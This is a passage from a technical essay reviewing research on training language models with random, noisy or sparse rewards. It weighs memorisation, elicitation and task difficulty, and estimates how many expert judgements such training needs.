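Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems, each with five or ten operations, to see what random reward does without memorised answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of each length and tested it on 300 more. True reward produced steady improvement. Random reward made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

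Wu and colleagues conclude that the gains on MATH-500 come from memorisation rather than mathematical ability. The experiment can't fully separate the two, because the new problems were also very hard to get exactly right. Their answers had many decimal places, so a reward of 1 or 0 would almost always have been 0. Wu and colleagues therefore gave partial credit in the true-reward runs, based on how close the model's answer was. Random reward may have failed on these problems because the model hadn't memorised the answers, or because it was rarely right to begin with, as in Chen and colleagues' runs on AIME problems.

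In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for memorised answers inside the network. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a copy that Shao and colleagues had trained on uninformative rewards. As training on wrong answers continued, the model assigned higher probability to the correct answers on MATH-500 but lower probability to the full text of question and answer. Llama and OLMo models became worse at predicting both. Yan and colleagues traced the retrieval of answers mainly to layers 18 to 20. When they restored those layers to their state before training, accuracy on a sample of supposedly memorised questions fell from 98% to 86%, while accuracy on questions that the model had solved all along barely changed.

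The weak point is that Yan and colleagues counted a question as memorised whenever the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That would include questions that the model solved because it had switched to writing code. The untrained model scored 78% on the sample in the same experiment, so it probably already got many of these questions right some of the time.

Yan and colleagues also ran a more selective test, in which they weakened the relevant part of the network only on questions that seemed to trigger it. This removed 19 of 128 gains on MATH-500 and left the LiveMathBench score unchanged. The intervention was only partial, so 19 may be an undercount, but the result falls far short of showing that memory explains most of the improvement.

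Results on a second test set, MinervaMath, also count against memory as the full explanation. Scores on it rose sharply with uninformative rewards, and Yan and colleagues treat it as contaminated. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only one of the set's 272 questions in the experiment with truncated questions.

### The same attempts, two different models

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found large gains from random reward on arithmetic word problems they had generated themselves, so the model could not simply have remembered the answers to published test questions.

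They used OLMo-2-7B, whose developers publish checkpoints, or saved copies, from throughout its training. One checkpoint was from the end of general training on 3.9 trillion tokens, mostly web pages, and the other was from after another 5 billion tokens of selected high-quality and task-focused text. The earlier checkpoint solved 2.5% of the word problems and the later one solved 13.5%.

Mao and colleagues recorded attempts from both checkpoints and gave the attempts random rewards. They then trained each checkpoint on each set, so that both learned from exactly the same attempts with exactly the same rewards. The table gives the average gain over 16 runs, in percentage points:

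| Which checkpoint wrote the attempts | Earlier checkpoint's gain | Later checkpoint's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Later | 2.9 | 13.7 |

The later checkpoint gained more from either set. The number of right attempts was the same for both checkpoints, so it cannot explain the difference. The later checkpoint must have gained more because it had about 0.1% more training, on carefully chosen text.

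In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the problems with strings of random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and give a number at the end. Trained this way, a slightly later checkpoint rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems in its best run. When they also removed the instruction, every score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Because neither the inputs nor the rewards contained any mathematics to learn from, the successful runs must have changed how the model used what it already knew, which is direct evidence of elicitation.

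However, the gains were unreliable. When the later checkpoint in the first experiment wrote its own attempts during training, it gained 26.8 points on average with random reward, but four of the eight runs accounted for most of this gain. Across twelve checkpoints from this later stage of training, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. To identify the successful runs on a hard task, a developer would still need correct feedback from experts, who would have to grade outputs from each run.

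Elicitation also has limits as an explanation. The checkpoint from the end of general training started at 2.5% and gained an average of 79.5 points with true reward, but only 4.3 with random reward. Correct feedback clearly improved this checkpoint in a way that random updates could not, either by teaching it a new skill or by bringing out one that was harder to reach.

### What this means for noisy-reward experiments

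These explanations are compatible. Memorised answers probably account for some of the gain on MATH-500, and better formatting and more use of code probably account for some of the rest. Clipping may make such changes more likely. In each case, the useful behaviour comes from the model's earlier training, and the reward adds no information about which answers are right. The gains therefore don't show that a reward carrying only a little information is enough.

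Qwen2.5-Math-7B gains 29.1 points when trained with true reward and 21.4 points with random reward. Suppose a developer trains it with noisy rewards and it gains 25 points. That is 86% of the gain from true reward, but only 3.6 points more than random reward would have produced. On this comparison, the noisy verdicts added less than half of the 7.7 points that they could have added. The subtraction is rough, since correct verdicts and random updates may bring out some of the same behaviour, but it shows why a noise experiment needs a comparison run with random reward (J = 0).

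Some of the optimists' evidence passes this test. When J was zero, Lv and colleagues' training collapsed, and Rad and colleagues' model gained less than a point. Random updates therefore can't explain what those models gained from noisy but still informative rewards. Plesner and colleagues' model gained about 11 points at a 50% flip rate. With clean rewards it gained 41, so most of that gain depended on the verdicts.

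Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one correctly graded problem raised its score by 26.0 points, only 4.6 more than random reward did. The one expert answer is therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

Even where the verdicts steered the model, they may have steered it toward a habit it already had, much as Lv and colleagues' reward for reasoning phrases did. Passing the J = 0 test shows that the model used information in the reward, but not that the same amount of information would teach it something new.

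### When elicitation would be enough

The best reply is that a developer may not care whether training teaches an ability or elicits one. If a model can already write a sound research report but usually writes a shallow one, the developer only needs to make it write sound ones reliably. On this view, the task of expert oversight is to elicit the ability, so evidence that elicitation takes little supervision is good news.

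Finding an existing habit to reward could take very little expert time. Suppose experts had to discover that Qwen2.5-Math-7B does better with code, succeeding 60.9% of the time with it and 28.0% without. Grading about 32 solutions of each kind would give them an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. At 15 minutes per solution, that is 16 hours of work. The developer could then reward code automatically, as Shao and colleagues did with the word "python", and no one would have to grade individual answers during training. Subtler habits would take far more grading to find. To detect a difference of five points around a 50% success rate, experts would have to grade more than 1,500 outputs of each kind.

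The experiments also give some reason to expect that better models have more hidden ability. Shao and colleagues found that smaller models were less likely to benefit from random reward, and Chen and colleagues saw larger gains in stronger models.

The reply works on a hard task only if the model already has the ability. Mao and colleagues also trained a very early OLMo-2 checkpoint, from about 1% of the way through its general training, and it gained half a point or less on average with either true or random reward. Hidden ability can also run out. When Shao and colleagues tried the same rewards on Qwen models that had already been through reinforcement learning, even true reward brought little improvement. Leading AI developers already use reinforcement learning heavily, so their models may have fewer easy gains left.

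If the reward carries no information, the model must also already favour the wanted behaviour. Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose model, wrote code in 92.2% of its MATH-500 solutions, but got only 39.9% of those right, compared with 61.5% of its solutions in words. One of the OLMo models wrote code 98% of the time and was right about half as often with code as without it. A process that strengthens the most common behaviour would make both models worse. When Shao and colleagues withheld uninformative rewards from solutions with code, the OLMo model improved by 8.9 points with the format reward and 5.5 with the wrong answer keys. Without that restriction, both rewards had lowered its score. But to choose the restriction, someone had to know that this model did worse with code.

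On hard tasks, a model's most common behaviour may often be a bad one. A model might check its sources in 10% of its research reports and only write as if it had in the other 90%. It can already check sources, so training would only need to elicit that behaviour. But random reward has no tendency to favour the careful reports, and clipping would tend to favour the careless ones because they are more common. The developer therefore needs a verifier that can tell the two apart, and if only a specialist can do so, the verifier's accuracy depends on expert judgement.

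## The case that the results stop at tasks the model can already partly solve

Other critics accept that a model can learn from noisy rewards, but argue that researchers have shown this only on tasks where the model already succeeds fairly often. Training can reinforce a right answer only after the model has produced one. If one attempt in a thousand is right, a verifier that approves 10% of wrong answers rewards about 100 wrong answers for every right one, even though its J is about 0.9.

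The earlier experiments fit this objection loosely. Noise did less harm to Plesner and colleagues' model, which started with a fairly high score, than to Rad and colleagues' model, which started with a low one. But the two experiments differed in too many other ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of difficulty.

A task can also be hard in two different ways. It can be hard to grade, because only a specialist can tell a good output from a bad one, or hard to do, because the model rarely produces a good one. A model might write a sound research report in four attempts out of ten even if few people could tell that it was sound. The objection applies only to tasks that are hard to do, so the optimists' argument could still hold for tasks that are only hard to grade.

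### The match between model and task

In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the surprising results depend on how well a model's existing abilities match the task. They measured this match with pass@k before training, then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems and logic puzzles.

By their classification, Qwen was a strong match for mathematics and Llama a weak one. Both models were strong matches for Operation and Counterfactual, two parts of a reasoning test designed to depend little on prior knowledge. Both were weak matches for SynLogic, a collection of 35 types of puzzle, and for most of the other logic tests. These are some of the scores, in percent:

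| Model and test | Match | Before training | True reward | Majority-vote reward | Random reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | Strong | 40.8 | 71.0 | 69.4 | 57.5 |
| Qwen, Operation | Strong | 27.2 | 82.4 | 56.4 | 53.6 |
| Qwen, Counterfactual | Strong | 17.2 | 79.6 | 16.3 | 30.8 |
| Llama, Operation | Strong | 60.4 | 76.0 | 67.2 | 69.2 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | Weak | 32.5 | 38.6 | 37.7 | 26.8 |
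| Qwen, SynLogic | Weak | 1.5 | 42.6 | 2.8 | 10.2 |
| Llama, SynLogic | Weak | 0.8 | 21.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |

The SynLogic rows are the most relevant to hard tasks because both models failed almost every puzzle at first, and early training batches sometimes contained no correct attempt. True reward still produced large gains, while majority-vote reward produced almost none. The models could therefore learn a task they nearly always failed, but they needed their answers to be graded correctly.

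The logic scores for each reward also come from a single training run on SynLogic puzzles. With random reward, that run raised Qwen's score by 26 points on Operation and by 9 on SynLogic. Since the training was the same, the difference must come from what Qwen could already do on each test. Memorised answers probably don't explain it, because neither model could complete any Operation question from part of its text.

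The pattern has exceptions. Majority-vote reward gave Llama most of the gain from true reward on MATH-500, where the match was weak, but did not help Qwen on Counterfactual, where it was strong. Wu, Wang and colleagues also give no cut-off between strong and weak matches, and Llama started higher on MATH-500 than Qwen did on Operation. The pattern is better understood as a tendency than as a rule that a developer could apply to a new task.

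Training on a single problem showed a similar split. One selected problem raised Qwen's MATH-500 score by 24 points, compared with 30 for the full training set, while one selected puzzle did not improve its SynLogic score. That puzzle was a poor test because Qwen never solved it, so the reward stayed at zero for all 300 steps. Wu, Wang and colleagues then tried two puzzles that Qwen had solved in 5 and 1 of 16 attempts. Qwen learned each within a few dozen steps and improved on other puzzles of the same type, but not on different types. One reference answer can therefore produce large gains even when the model rarely succeeds at first, but a varied task may need at least one answer for every type of problem it contains.

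They also trained models on only the right attempts or only the wrong ones. In mathematics, Qwen did almost as well either way. On SynLogic, its score rose from 1.5% to 24.8% when it learned only from right attempts and stayed at 1.5% when it learned only from wrong ones. When right answers are rare, ruling out some wrong ones helps little because so many others remain, so most of the learning depends on the few rewarded successes.

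However, random and majority-vote rewards carry no outside information, so these experiments can't show how well a partly accurate verifier would train a model on a task that is a weak match for it.

### Wrong answer keys in three subjects

Rahman, Shen and colleagues came closer to testing that in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026). They trained Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, science and graph puzzles, such as finding the largest island on a grid. Models' original training includes a lot of mathematics but few graph puzzles.

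The first experiments varied the number of tasks from 8 to 2,048. With eight tasks, a full run used eight reference answers to grade about 250,000 attempts. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved on its eight mathematics problems for about 300 steps, and by then its MATH-500 score had risen by 29.7 points. A run with 2,048 problems had gained no more by that step. Llama-3.2-3B levelled off on its eight problems within 55 steps. It gained 10.8 points on MATH-500, but its score then fell, and it needed at least 512 problems to learn much more.

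Even 512 reference answers is a small number for experts to write, so this result supports the view that hard tasks with definite answers need little expert oversight. But some of the gains may come from drawing out ability the model already had. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on eight graph puzzles, gained 8.3 and 19.8 points on the two kinds of puzzle but 21.0 points on MATH-500. Shao and colleagues got about the same MATH-500 gain from this model with random reward.

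To test the effect of noise, Rahman and colleagues gave a share of the tasks a wrong answer key. For each of these tasks, they sampled 96 answers from the model and used its most common wrong answer as the key. When up to 30% of the keys were wrong, most models did about as well as with correct keys. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong keys. Llama got worse in mathematics and science when 50% or more of the keys were wrong, and so did Qwen on graph puzzles.

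These percentages are shares of tasks with wrong keys, not flip rates, so the net signal, J, must be calculated differently. On a task with a wrong key, right attempts earn nothing, and wrong attempts earn a reward whenever they match the key. If 30% of wrong attempts match it, J on that task is −0.3. Averaged over all tasks, J is then 0.35 with 50% wrong keys and 0.09 with 70%. Assuming that match rate, Llama and the graph-puzzle models did worse while J was still clearly positive.

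Qwen models improved at mathematics even when almost every key was wrong, which makes the average J negative. They evidently didn't need correct keys for much of their gain, so we can't conclude from their tolerance that 30% correct keys would be enough to teach a model something new.

Rahman and colleagues think the important difference is whether a model's reasoning supports its answers. They had a language model judge this and found that Llama often gave correct mathematics answers after steps that did not justify them. Llama also learned wrong answers almost as fast as right ones, which suggests memorisation. In the other two subjects, the share of well-supported answers did not distinguish the models, so the researchers had to measure how many different well-supported lines of reasoning each model produced. Because they adjusted the measure in this way, it needs a further test.

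They tried to make Llama able to learn in these settings by training the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on about 52 billion more tokens of mathematical text, then on worked reasoning for 43,500 problems. After both steps, the model could learn from eight tasks, from majority-vote reward, and with 70% of the answer keys wrong. Worked reasoning alone gave modest gains in the first two settings but none with wrong keys. Further pretraining followed by solutions without the reasoning gave modest gains with wrong keys and none in the other two settings.

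The repair is good evidence that earlier training determines how much noise a model can tolerate. But Rahman and colleagues kept only worked examples with correct final answers, so much of the supervision moved to an earlier stage. Experts would need almost 11,000 hours to check 43,500 solutions at 15 minutes each.

No model, prepared or not, was trained on the hardest tasks. Before training, each model attempted each task 16 times, and Rahman and colleagues removed every task with 0 or 16 correct attempts. They then drew about equally from the tasks with each count from 1 to 15, so the average pass rate in a large training set was probably near 50%, where GRPO learns fastest. The results with wrong keys therefore show that some models tolerate less noise than others even on tasks of moderate difficulty, but they don't show how much noise a model tolerates on tasks it almost never solves.

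### The pass@k debate

Even accurate rewards may not be enough on tasks that a model never solves. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning with correct rewards. The trained models did better with a single attempt per problem, but with many attempts the original models matched or beat them and solved some problems that the trained models no longer could. Yue, Chen and colleagues concluded that training had made existing solutions more likely without adding new ones.

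If the results stop at tasks the model can already partly solve, no number of expert judgements of final outputs can teach it a task beyond its reach. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes this limit to the familiar problem that a group of attempts with no correct answer leaves nothing to reinforce. It argues that the model needs some outside structure, such as a sequence of easier problems, before rewards can help.

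Pass@k is an imperfect measure of ability because a model can reach a right answer by luck or bad reasoning, and more attempts give it more chances to do so. Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on eight problems. Its average score on MATH-500 rose by 29.7 points but its pass@16 rose by only 2.6, so it mainly became more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. On the harder AIME 2024 questions, its average rose by 7.3 points and its pass@16 by 16.7. That looks more like an increase in the range of problems it could solve, though the test has only 30 questions and 16 attempts are too few to show everything the untrained model could do.

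### Learning from no initial successes

The clearest evidence against a fixed limit comes from tasks designed to be new. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted an old computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the game, so no model could have seen the solutions. In one family of problems, the program had to accept any tape containing a given sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts at each.

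Sun and colleagues made no progress with ordinary pass-or-fail training. They then gave partial credit for the share of test cases each program passed, which brought the rate of full solutions to below 1%. After they switched back to pass-or-fail training, the model barely improved for about 450 steps, then suddenly learned to solve nearly every problem.

Sun and colleagues also cite ProRL, in which Liu and colleagues trained a model for much longer than usual and reported new abilities on puzzles it had handled poorly. ProRL used a broad mixture of tasks, so the cause of the improvement is difficult to identify, though it is clearer in the factory problems.

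The method did not work on a harder family of factory problems, where partial credit rose a little but the model still fully solved none of them. Practice on easier problems could replace partial credit, but only if those problems resembled the target ones. Problems about matching colour patterns prepared the model well, while equally difficult problems about treating colours as binary numbers did not.

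Partial credit also gives the model more information than a pass or fail verdict. A computer can run each test case quickly, but a research report has no test cases, so an expert would have to judge its parts separately, which takes longer than giving one overall grade. In the factory experiment, learning a task from zero required a more informative verifier, and on an expert task that could mean more oversight.

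A developer might be able to teach the parts of a hard task separately, using checkable exercises, and reserve experts for the whole task. Sun and colleagues trained a model to write simulations of bouncing balls, with features such as gravity or a moving box in separate problems. On several combinations that it had never practised, its success rate rose from almost zero to between 60% and 70%. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) cites two 2025 studies, by Yuan and colleagues and by Park and colleagues, in which models learned basic skills from examples and then learned to combine them through reinforcement learning. But the success rate of Sun and colleagues' model stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as motions that repeat exactly.

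### Rare successes

Most hard tasks probably have a pass rate that is very low but not zero. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied this case with tiny language models trained only on data they had written themselves. In their game, a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer will work. After the key has failed twice, the hammer is the better choice. They controlled how often a model would try the hammer by changing the training data.

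When the switch appeared in 1 of 23 such decisions in the training data, 21 of 30 runs learned it. When it appeared in 1 of 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it, and training made the switch even rarer. But with four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned it at the 1-in-232 rate.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could use the expected number of groups in which the new action wins at least once to predict which runs would learn. About 10 such groups gave a 10% chance of learning, 35 gave 50% and 80 gave 90%. The exact numbers apply only to this game. One successful run also learned to use the hammer on a type of obstacle where it had never tried the hammer, so learning from successes on some tasks can carry over to tasks with no successes.

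This partly supports the optimists, because it suggests that more computing power can make up for rare successes. But the rewards came from the game itself, which never scored a failure as a success. With a noisy verifier, false successes would compete with the few real ones, so training would presumably need more successful groups.

Whether a model learns from rare successes also depends on the training method. In a text maze, *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that GRPO did not reliably improve a model that rarely found the shortest path at first, while a method that gives more weight to rare successes did better. Sometimes the best remedy is an easier task. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training models, describes a run in which the model trained for 156 steps on a task it never solved. The run began to work only after the developers started with something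 easier.

A model can improve slowly on some hard problems even after it has solved them a few times. Chen, He and Zhao trained three small models on mathematics with correct answer keys and tracked the problems that each model initially solved less than 10% of the time. Qwen2.5-3B made no correct attempt at 47% of these problems in at least one of three training runs. On another 17%, it earned some rewards but still had a pass rate below 10% at the end.

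Chen, He and Zhao tried to get the other two models to learn these problems by reusing earlier correct attempts, so that every group had one, and by increasing the group size to 64. Neither change closed the gap with problems that the models learned normally. Many of the correct attempts contained incoherent or wrong steps, so rewarding them may have reinforced reasoning that would not work on other problems.

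*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (Chakma, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with the smallest model and found that it did improve on the supposedly unlearnable problems, at about a third of the rate of the other hard problems. Its average pass rate on them rose by 12 to 13 percentage points within 120 steps. Of 218 problems that had gone unrewarded in training, the model solved 116 at least once when given 128 more attempts. Together, the two papers suggest that models learn hard problems slowly and unevenly from accurate rewards, but that few hard problems are impossible to learn.

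### Imperfect judges on problems the model mostly fails

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested an imperfect verifier directly on hard problems. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics and used a much larger language model to estimate the probability that each answer was right. The larger model never saw the answer key, but they had adjusted its probabilities beforehand using 1,024 graded responses.

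On a broad set of 5,584 problems, the judge worked as well as the key. The model's MATH-500 score rose from 72.2% to 76.8% with the judge and to 76.9% with the key. Random reward added less than a point, so the gain came from the verdicts.

Agnihotri and Kapoor then trained the model only on the 1,758 problems that it mostly failed. The model reached 74.1% with the judge and 75.3% with the key. Training with the judge now produced about three fifths of the gain from training with the key, though the difference could be due to chance. The judge had also become overconfident on these problems. In an experiment with wrong labels, *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found the largest losses on the difficult AIME questions.

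This is some of the best evidence that noise tolerance weakens on harder problems without disappearing. But the model sometimes solved even these problems, and all the problems had short answers. A language model that grades research reports may have much less evidence to base its grades on.

### Whether stronger models solve the problem

Optimists can reply that whether a task is too hard depends on the model. Rahman and colleagues' smaller models failed all 16 attempts at every graph puzzle, while models with 7 and 8 billion parameters solved enough of them to train on. Llama also learned little from noisy rewards before their repair and a good deal after it. If general progress keeps raising pass rates, developers could wait until models can sometimes solve a task and then train on it with cheap, noisy grades.

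This reply is convincing for any fixed list of tasks. But when a model masters one task, developers move on to harder ones, where right answers are again rare. When Sun and colleagues compared models on the factory game in 2025, GPT-5 had some success on medium problems that other models almost always failed, but none of the models solved the hard ones. A stronger model may change which tasks are hard without reducing their number, and experts may then have different tasks to check.

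The experiments trained models with at most 8 billion parameters, so they can't show where the boundary lies for leading models. A developer would have to measure it. If experts grade one output on each of 30 tasks and find none correct, the average pass rate is probably below 10%. At 15 minutes per output, the grading would take less than eight hours.

An average pass rate could still hide tasks that the model never solves. A rate of 30% might mean that the model solves every task about a third of the time, or that it always solves three tenths of them and never solves the rest. In the second case, training has no room to improve performance on the easy tasks and no correct attempts to reinforce on the others. Telling the two cases apart requires repeated attempts at the same tasks. When Chakma and colleagues used 8 to 16 attempts per problem to identify the hard ones, two rounds of sampling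 produced lists that overlapped by only 63% to 73%. They estimate that an overlap of 90% would require 242 attempts per problem. A program can grade 242 attempts in moments, but an expert would need about 60 hours for each task.

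## How many expert judgements noise tolerance saves or costs

Even if both groups of critics are wrong and noisy rewards can teach a model new abilities on hard tasks, the optimists still have to show that developers need few correct grades. Tolerance of wrong grades doesn't establish this, because it comes from averaging over a great many grades. If experts supply the grades, they have to supply a great many, and the less accurate the grades are, the more of them training requires.

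We can estimate how many more judgements are needed from how the training program uses each attempt. The program multiplies r − m, the attempt's reward minus the average reward, by g, the gradient term, which is the change to the model's parameters that would make the attempt more probable. It then averages (r − m)g over all the attempts to get the update. For simplicity, we assume that the size of g does not depend on the reward, and that a single attempt gives little information about the best direction for the update. The results are only rough for real models, because right and wrong attempts can differ in length and style.

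### Random spot-checking

Suppose experts grade a randomly chosen share c of the outputs. To make up for the missing grades, the program divides r − m by c for each graded output and lets the others contribute nothing. If c is 10%, one output in ten counts ten times over. On average, an output contributes

c × (r − m)g / c + (1 − c) × 0 = (r − m)g

This is what it would contribute if experts graded everything, so the update is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. But the average squared contribution is

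c × [(r − m)g / c]² = [(r − m)g]² / c

This is 1/c times as large as with full grading, and it determines how widely the updates scatter around their average. Averaging over n outputs divides the scatter by n. A run of n outputs is therefore only about as informative as nc fully graded outputs, and nc is the number the experts graded. If they grade 1,000 outputs out of 100,000, the developer would have learned about as much by generating only those 1,000.

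*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda, called this setting semi-supervised reinforcement learning and warned that a program which ignores the ungraded attempts will generally learn very slowly. It proposed testing whether a program that sees its reward on a random 10% of attempts can learn nearly as fast as one that always sees it. The calculation implies that random checking alone cannot achieve this. The ungraded attempts help only if something else provides information about them, such as a model trained to predict the experts' grades.

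GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so how the experts spread their grades also matters. If they graded 1,000 of 100,000 outputs at random, only about 34 of the 12,500 groups of eight would contain at least two graded outputs. They would do better to grade all eight outputs in 125 groups, which is also 1,000 grades.

### The price of wrong verdicts

Now suppose that every output gets a verdict, but the verifier makes random errors. Right outputs then earn only J more than wrong ones on average, so the useful part of the update shrinks to J times its former size. The scatter depends on the variance of the rewards. With p for the pass rate and q for the share of outputs that get a reward, the variance is p(1 − p) for a perfect verifier and q(1 − q) for a noisy one, as in Rad and colleagues' model. To make the update as reliable as it would be with correct verdicts, the developer has to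 multiply the number of verdicts by

label cost = q(1 − q) / [J² × p(1 − p)]

J is squared because averaging works slowly. A signal half as strong needs four times as many verdicts.

With 40% of verdicts flipped, J is 0.2. The run then needs 25 times as many verdicts as it would without flips if the pass rate is 50%, and about 600 times as many if the pass rate is 1%. The increase is larger at 1% because the verifier rewards 40% of the many wrong outputs, so only 1.5% of rewarded outputs are right, compared with 60% at a pass rate of 50%.

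The label cost for several kinds of verifier is:

| Verifier's errors | J | Pass rate 50% | Pass rate 10% | Pass rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 15 |
| 40% of verdicts flipped | 0.2 | 25 | 68 | 607 |
| 70% false negatives only | 0.3 | 5.7 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| 70% false positives only | 0.3 | 5.7 | 24 | 234 |
| Language model judging MATH-500 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 10 | 90 |

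The last row uses the error rates that Gupta and Joshi report for that judge, on the assumption that these rates stay the same as problems get harder.

In the two rows with a J of 0.3, false positives require about 70 times as many verdicts as false negatives on hard tasks with a pass rate of 1%. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) includes a small test comparing the two kinds of error at low noise rates. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO averaged 48.4% on six benchmarks with clean rewards, 47.8% with 10% false negatives, and 46.8% with 10% false positives.

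An older result gives a lower figure for the extra samples that noise requires, but it understates them when successes are rare. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) proved for a simpler learning method that noisy rewards require at most on the order of 1/J² times as many samples as clean ones, if the program knows the error rates and corrects for them. At a J of 0.2, that is 25 times, whatever the pass rate. But the proof compares a guarantee for noisy rewards with one for clean rewards, and both allow for rewards that vary a lot. When successes are rare, clean rewards hardly vary, so a run with clean verdicts needs far fewer samples than its guarantee allows. Noise removes this advantage, which raises the ratio by another factor of about 24 at a 1% pass rate.

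With real verifiers, the share of rewarded outputs that are bad also rises as problems get harder. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B attempt mathematics problems up to eight times each, and a program compared its final answers with a key. Three mathematicians with doctorates checked 300 solutions that the program had accepted. They rejected 28% when the model needed one or two attempts to get a solution accepted, 35% when it needed three or four, and 49% when it needed five to eight. Many of the rejected solutions probably reached the right answer by bad reasoning, which a program that checks only answers can't detect. Two language models that judged larger samples rejected only 24% and 13% in the hardest group, so they would have been poor substitutes for the mathematicians.

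### Why rescaling does not recover the loss

If noise only shrinks the signal, a developer might hope to scale it back up. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, argues that GRPO already does this. Flipping verdicts at random scales down and shifts the expected reward, and GRPO's advantage stays the same when every reward in a group is scaled down or shifted equally. Hou concludes that the shrinkage cancels exactly, leaving only a smaller effect from added variance.

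That would be true if each attempt earned its expected reward, but each attempt still earns 0 or 1, and the standard deviation that GRPO divides by includes the noise. Dividing by it shrinks the signal by the square root of the factor by which noise increases the number of labels needed. At Hou's starting pass rate of 18%, about 72% of the signal remains when 10% of labels are flipped, and 32% remains when 30% are flipped. Adam, the optimizer Hou used, automatically adjusts the size of the updates and can restore some of their strength, but it enlarges the noise along with the signal.

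A linear correction can use the verifier's known error rates to make the average reward equal the true one. El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou (2025) point out in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that this has no effect in GRPO, because the standardization removes it. Their method corrects the update instead, and it raised accuracy on mathematics tasks by up to 6.7 points over the same reward models without correction. Correction can therefore make better use of noisy verdicts, but it can't add information that the verdicts never contained.

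### Runs with verdicts to spare

Hou's experiments also give the optimists their best reply to the formula. Hou trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on grade-school mathematics, twice at each noise level. With 10% of verdicts flipped, the runs kept 91% and 106% of the gain from clean training. With 30% flipped, they kept 61% and 83%, measured at an earlier point in training. The runs with 30% flipped kept most of the gain even though, by the formula, it takes about ten such verdicts to match one clean verdict at the starting pass rate, a number that falls toward six as the model improves.

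Plesner and colleagues' results on code support the same conclusion. Flipping every reward in a group leaves the size of its advantages unchanged, so the number of labels needed rises by a factor of 1/J² at any pass rate. With 30% of groups flipped, that factor is about six, yet their model peaked at 88.0%, compared with 90.0% with clean rewards.

If a set of noisy verdicts is equivalent to a sixth as many clean ones, yet trains a model almost as well as the full clean set, then the clean run probably had more verdicts than it needed, and a sixth as many might have been enough. This inference is reasonable, and it is the most direct argument that noise tolerance reduces the number of labels needed. But the saving comes from the surplus in the clean run, and a developer could measure that surplus more reliably by training on fewer clean verdicts. Part of the gain may also have needed no correct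 verdicts, since Plesner and colleagues' model improved somewhat even at a 50% flip rate.

A surplus on moderate tasks is also no evidence of a surplus on hard tasks, because at a pass rate of 1%, only about 960 of a run's 12,500 groups of eight attempts contain both right and wrong ones.

### Groups with no right answer

On a hard task, all eight attempts in most groups fail, and the program rightly learns nothing from them. If the verifier mistakenly approves one attempt, that attempt gets an advantage of about +2.65, the same as the only correct answer in a group would get, and the other seven get about −0.38 each.

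These groups can outnumber the useful ones. With a pass rate of 1% and a false positive rate of 10%, about 53% of all groups contain a rewarded error and no right answer, while fewer than 8% contain any right answer. Even if the mistaken updates eventually cancel out, the developer has to pay for enough verdicts for that to happen.

Accurate experts would avoid the mistaken updates, but most of their work would produce no update. In an extreme case, Hou's model solved 0.08% of the problems when the prompt contained only instructions, so 99.4% of groups of eight attempts would have contained no right answer. Hou calculated that a planned run of 6,400 groups would have yielded about 40 useful ones. A computer graded the attempts, but experts who spent 15 minutes on each would have needed 12,800 hours for the whole run, or 320 hours per useful group.

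Hou solved the problem by adding three worked examples to the prompt. The pass rate rose to 18.3%, and about 80% of groups became useful. The problems were easy, and the model had mostly failed to understand what kind of answer to give, so three examples won't help as much with a research report. Still, an expert who writes a few good examples before training may save far more time than one who grades faster.

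Information theory gives another way to see how little a verdict is worth on a hard task. The essay *bits per sample* points out that a pass or fail verdict is most informative when it is hardest to predict. For a pass rate p, it carries at most

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. That is 1 bit at a pass rate of 50%, but only 0.08 bits at 1%, where the expert almost always reports a failure. Being told the right answer carries −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at 50% and 6.6 bits at 1%. By this measure, an expert who writes out the answer to a hard question provides about 80 times as much information as one who grades an attempt at it. The comparison assumes that the question has one short answer. Writing a whole research report takes much longer than grading one, and the result is only one of many good reports.

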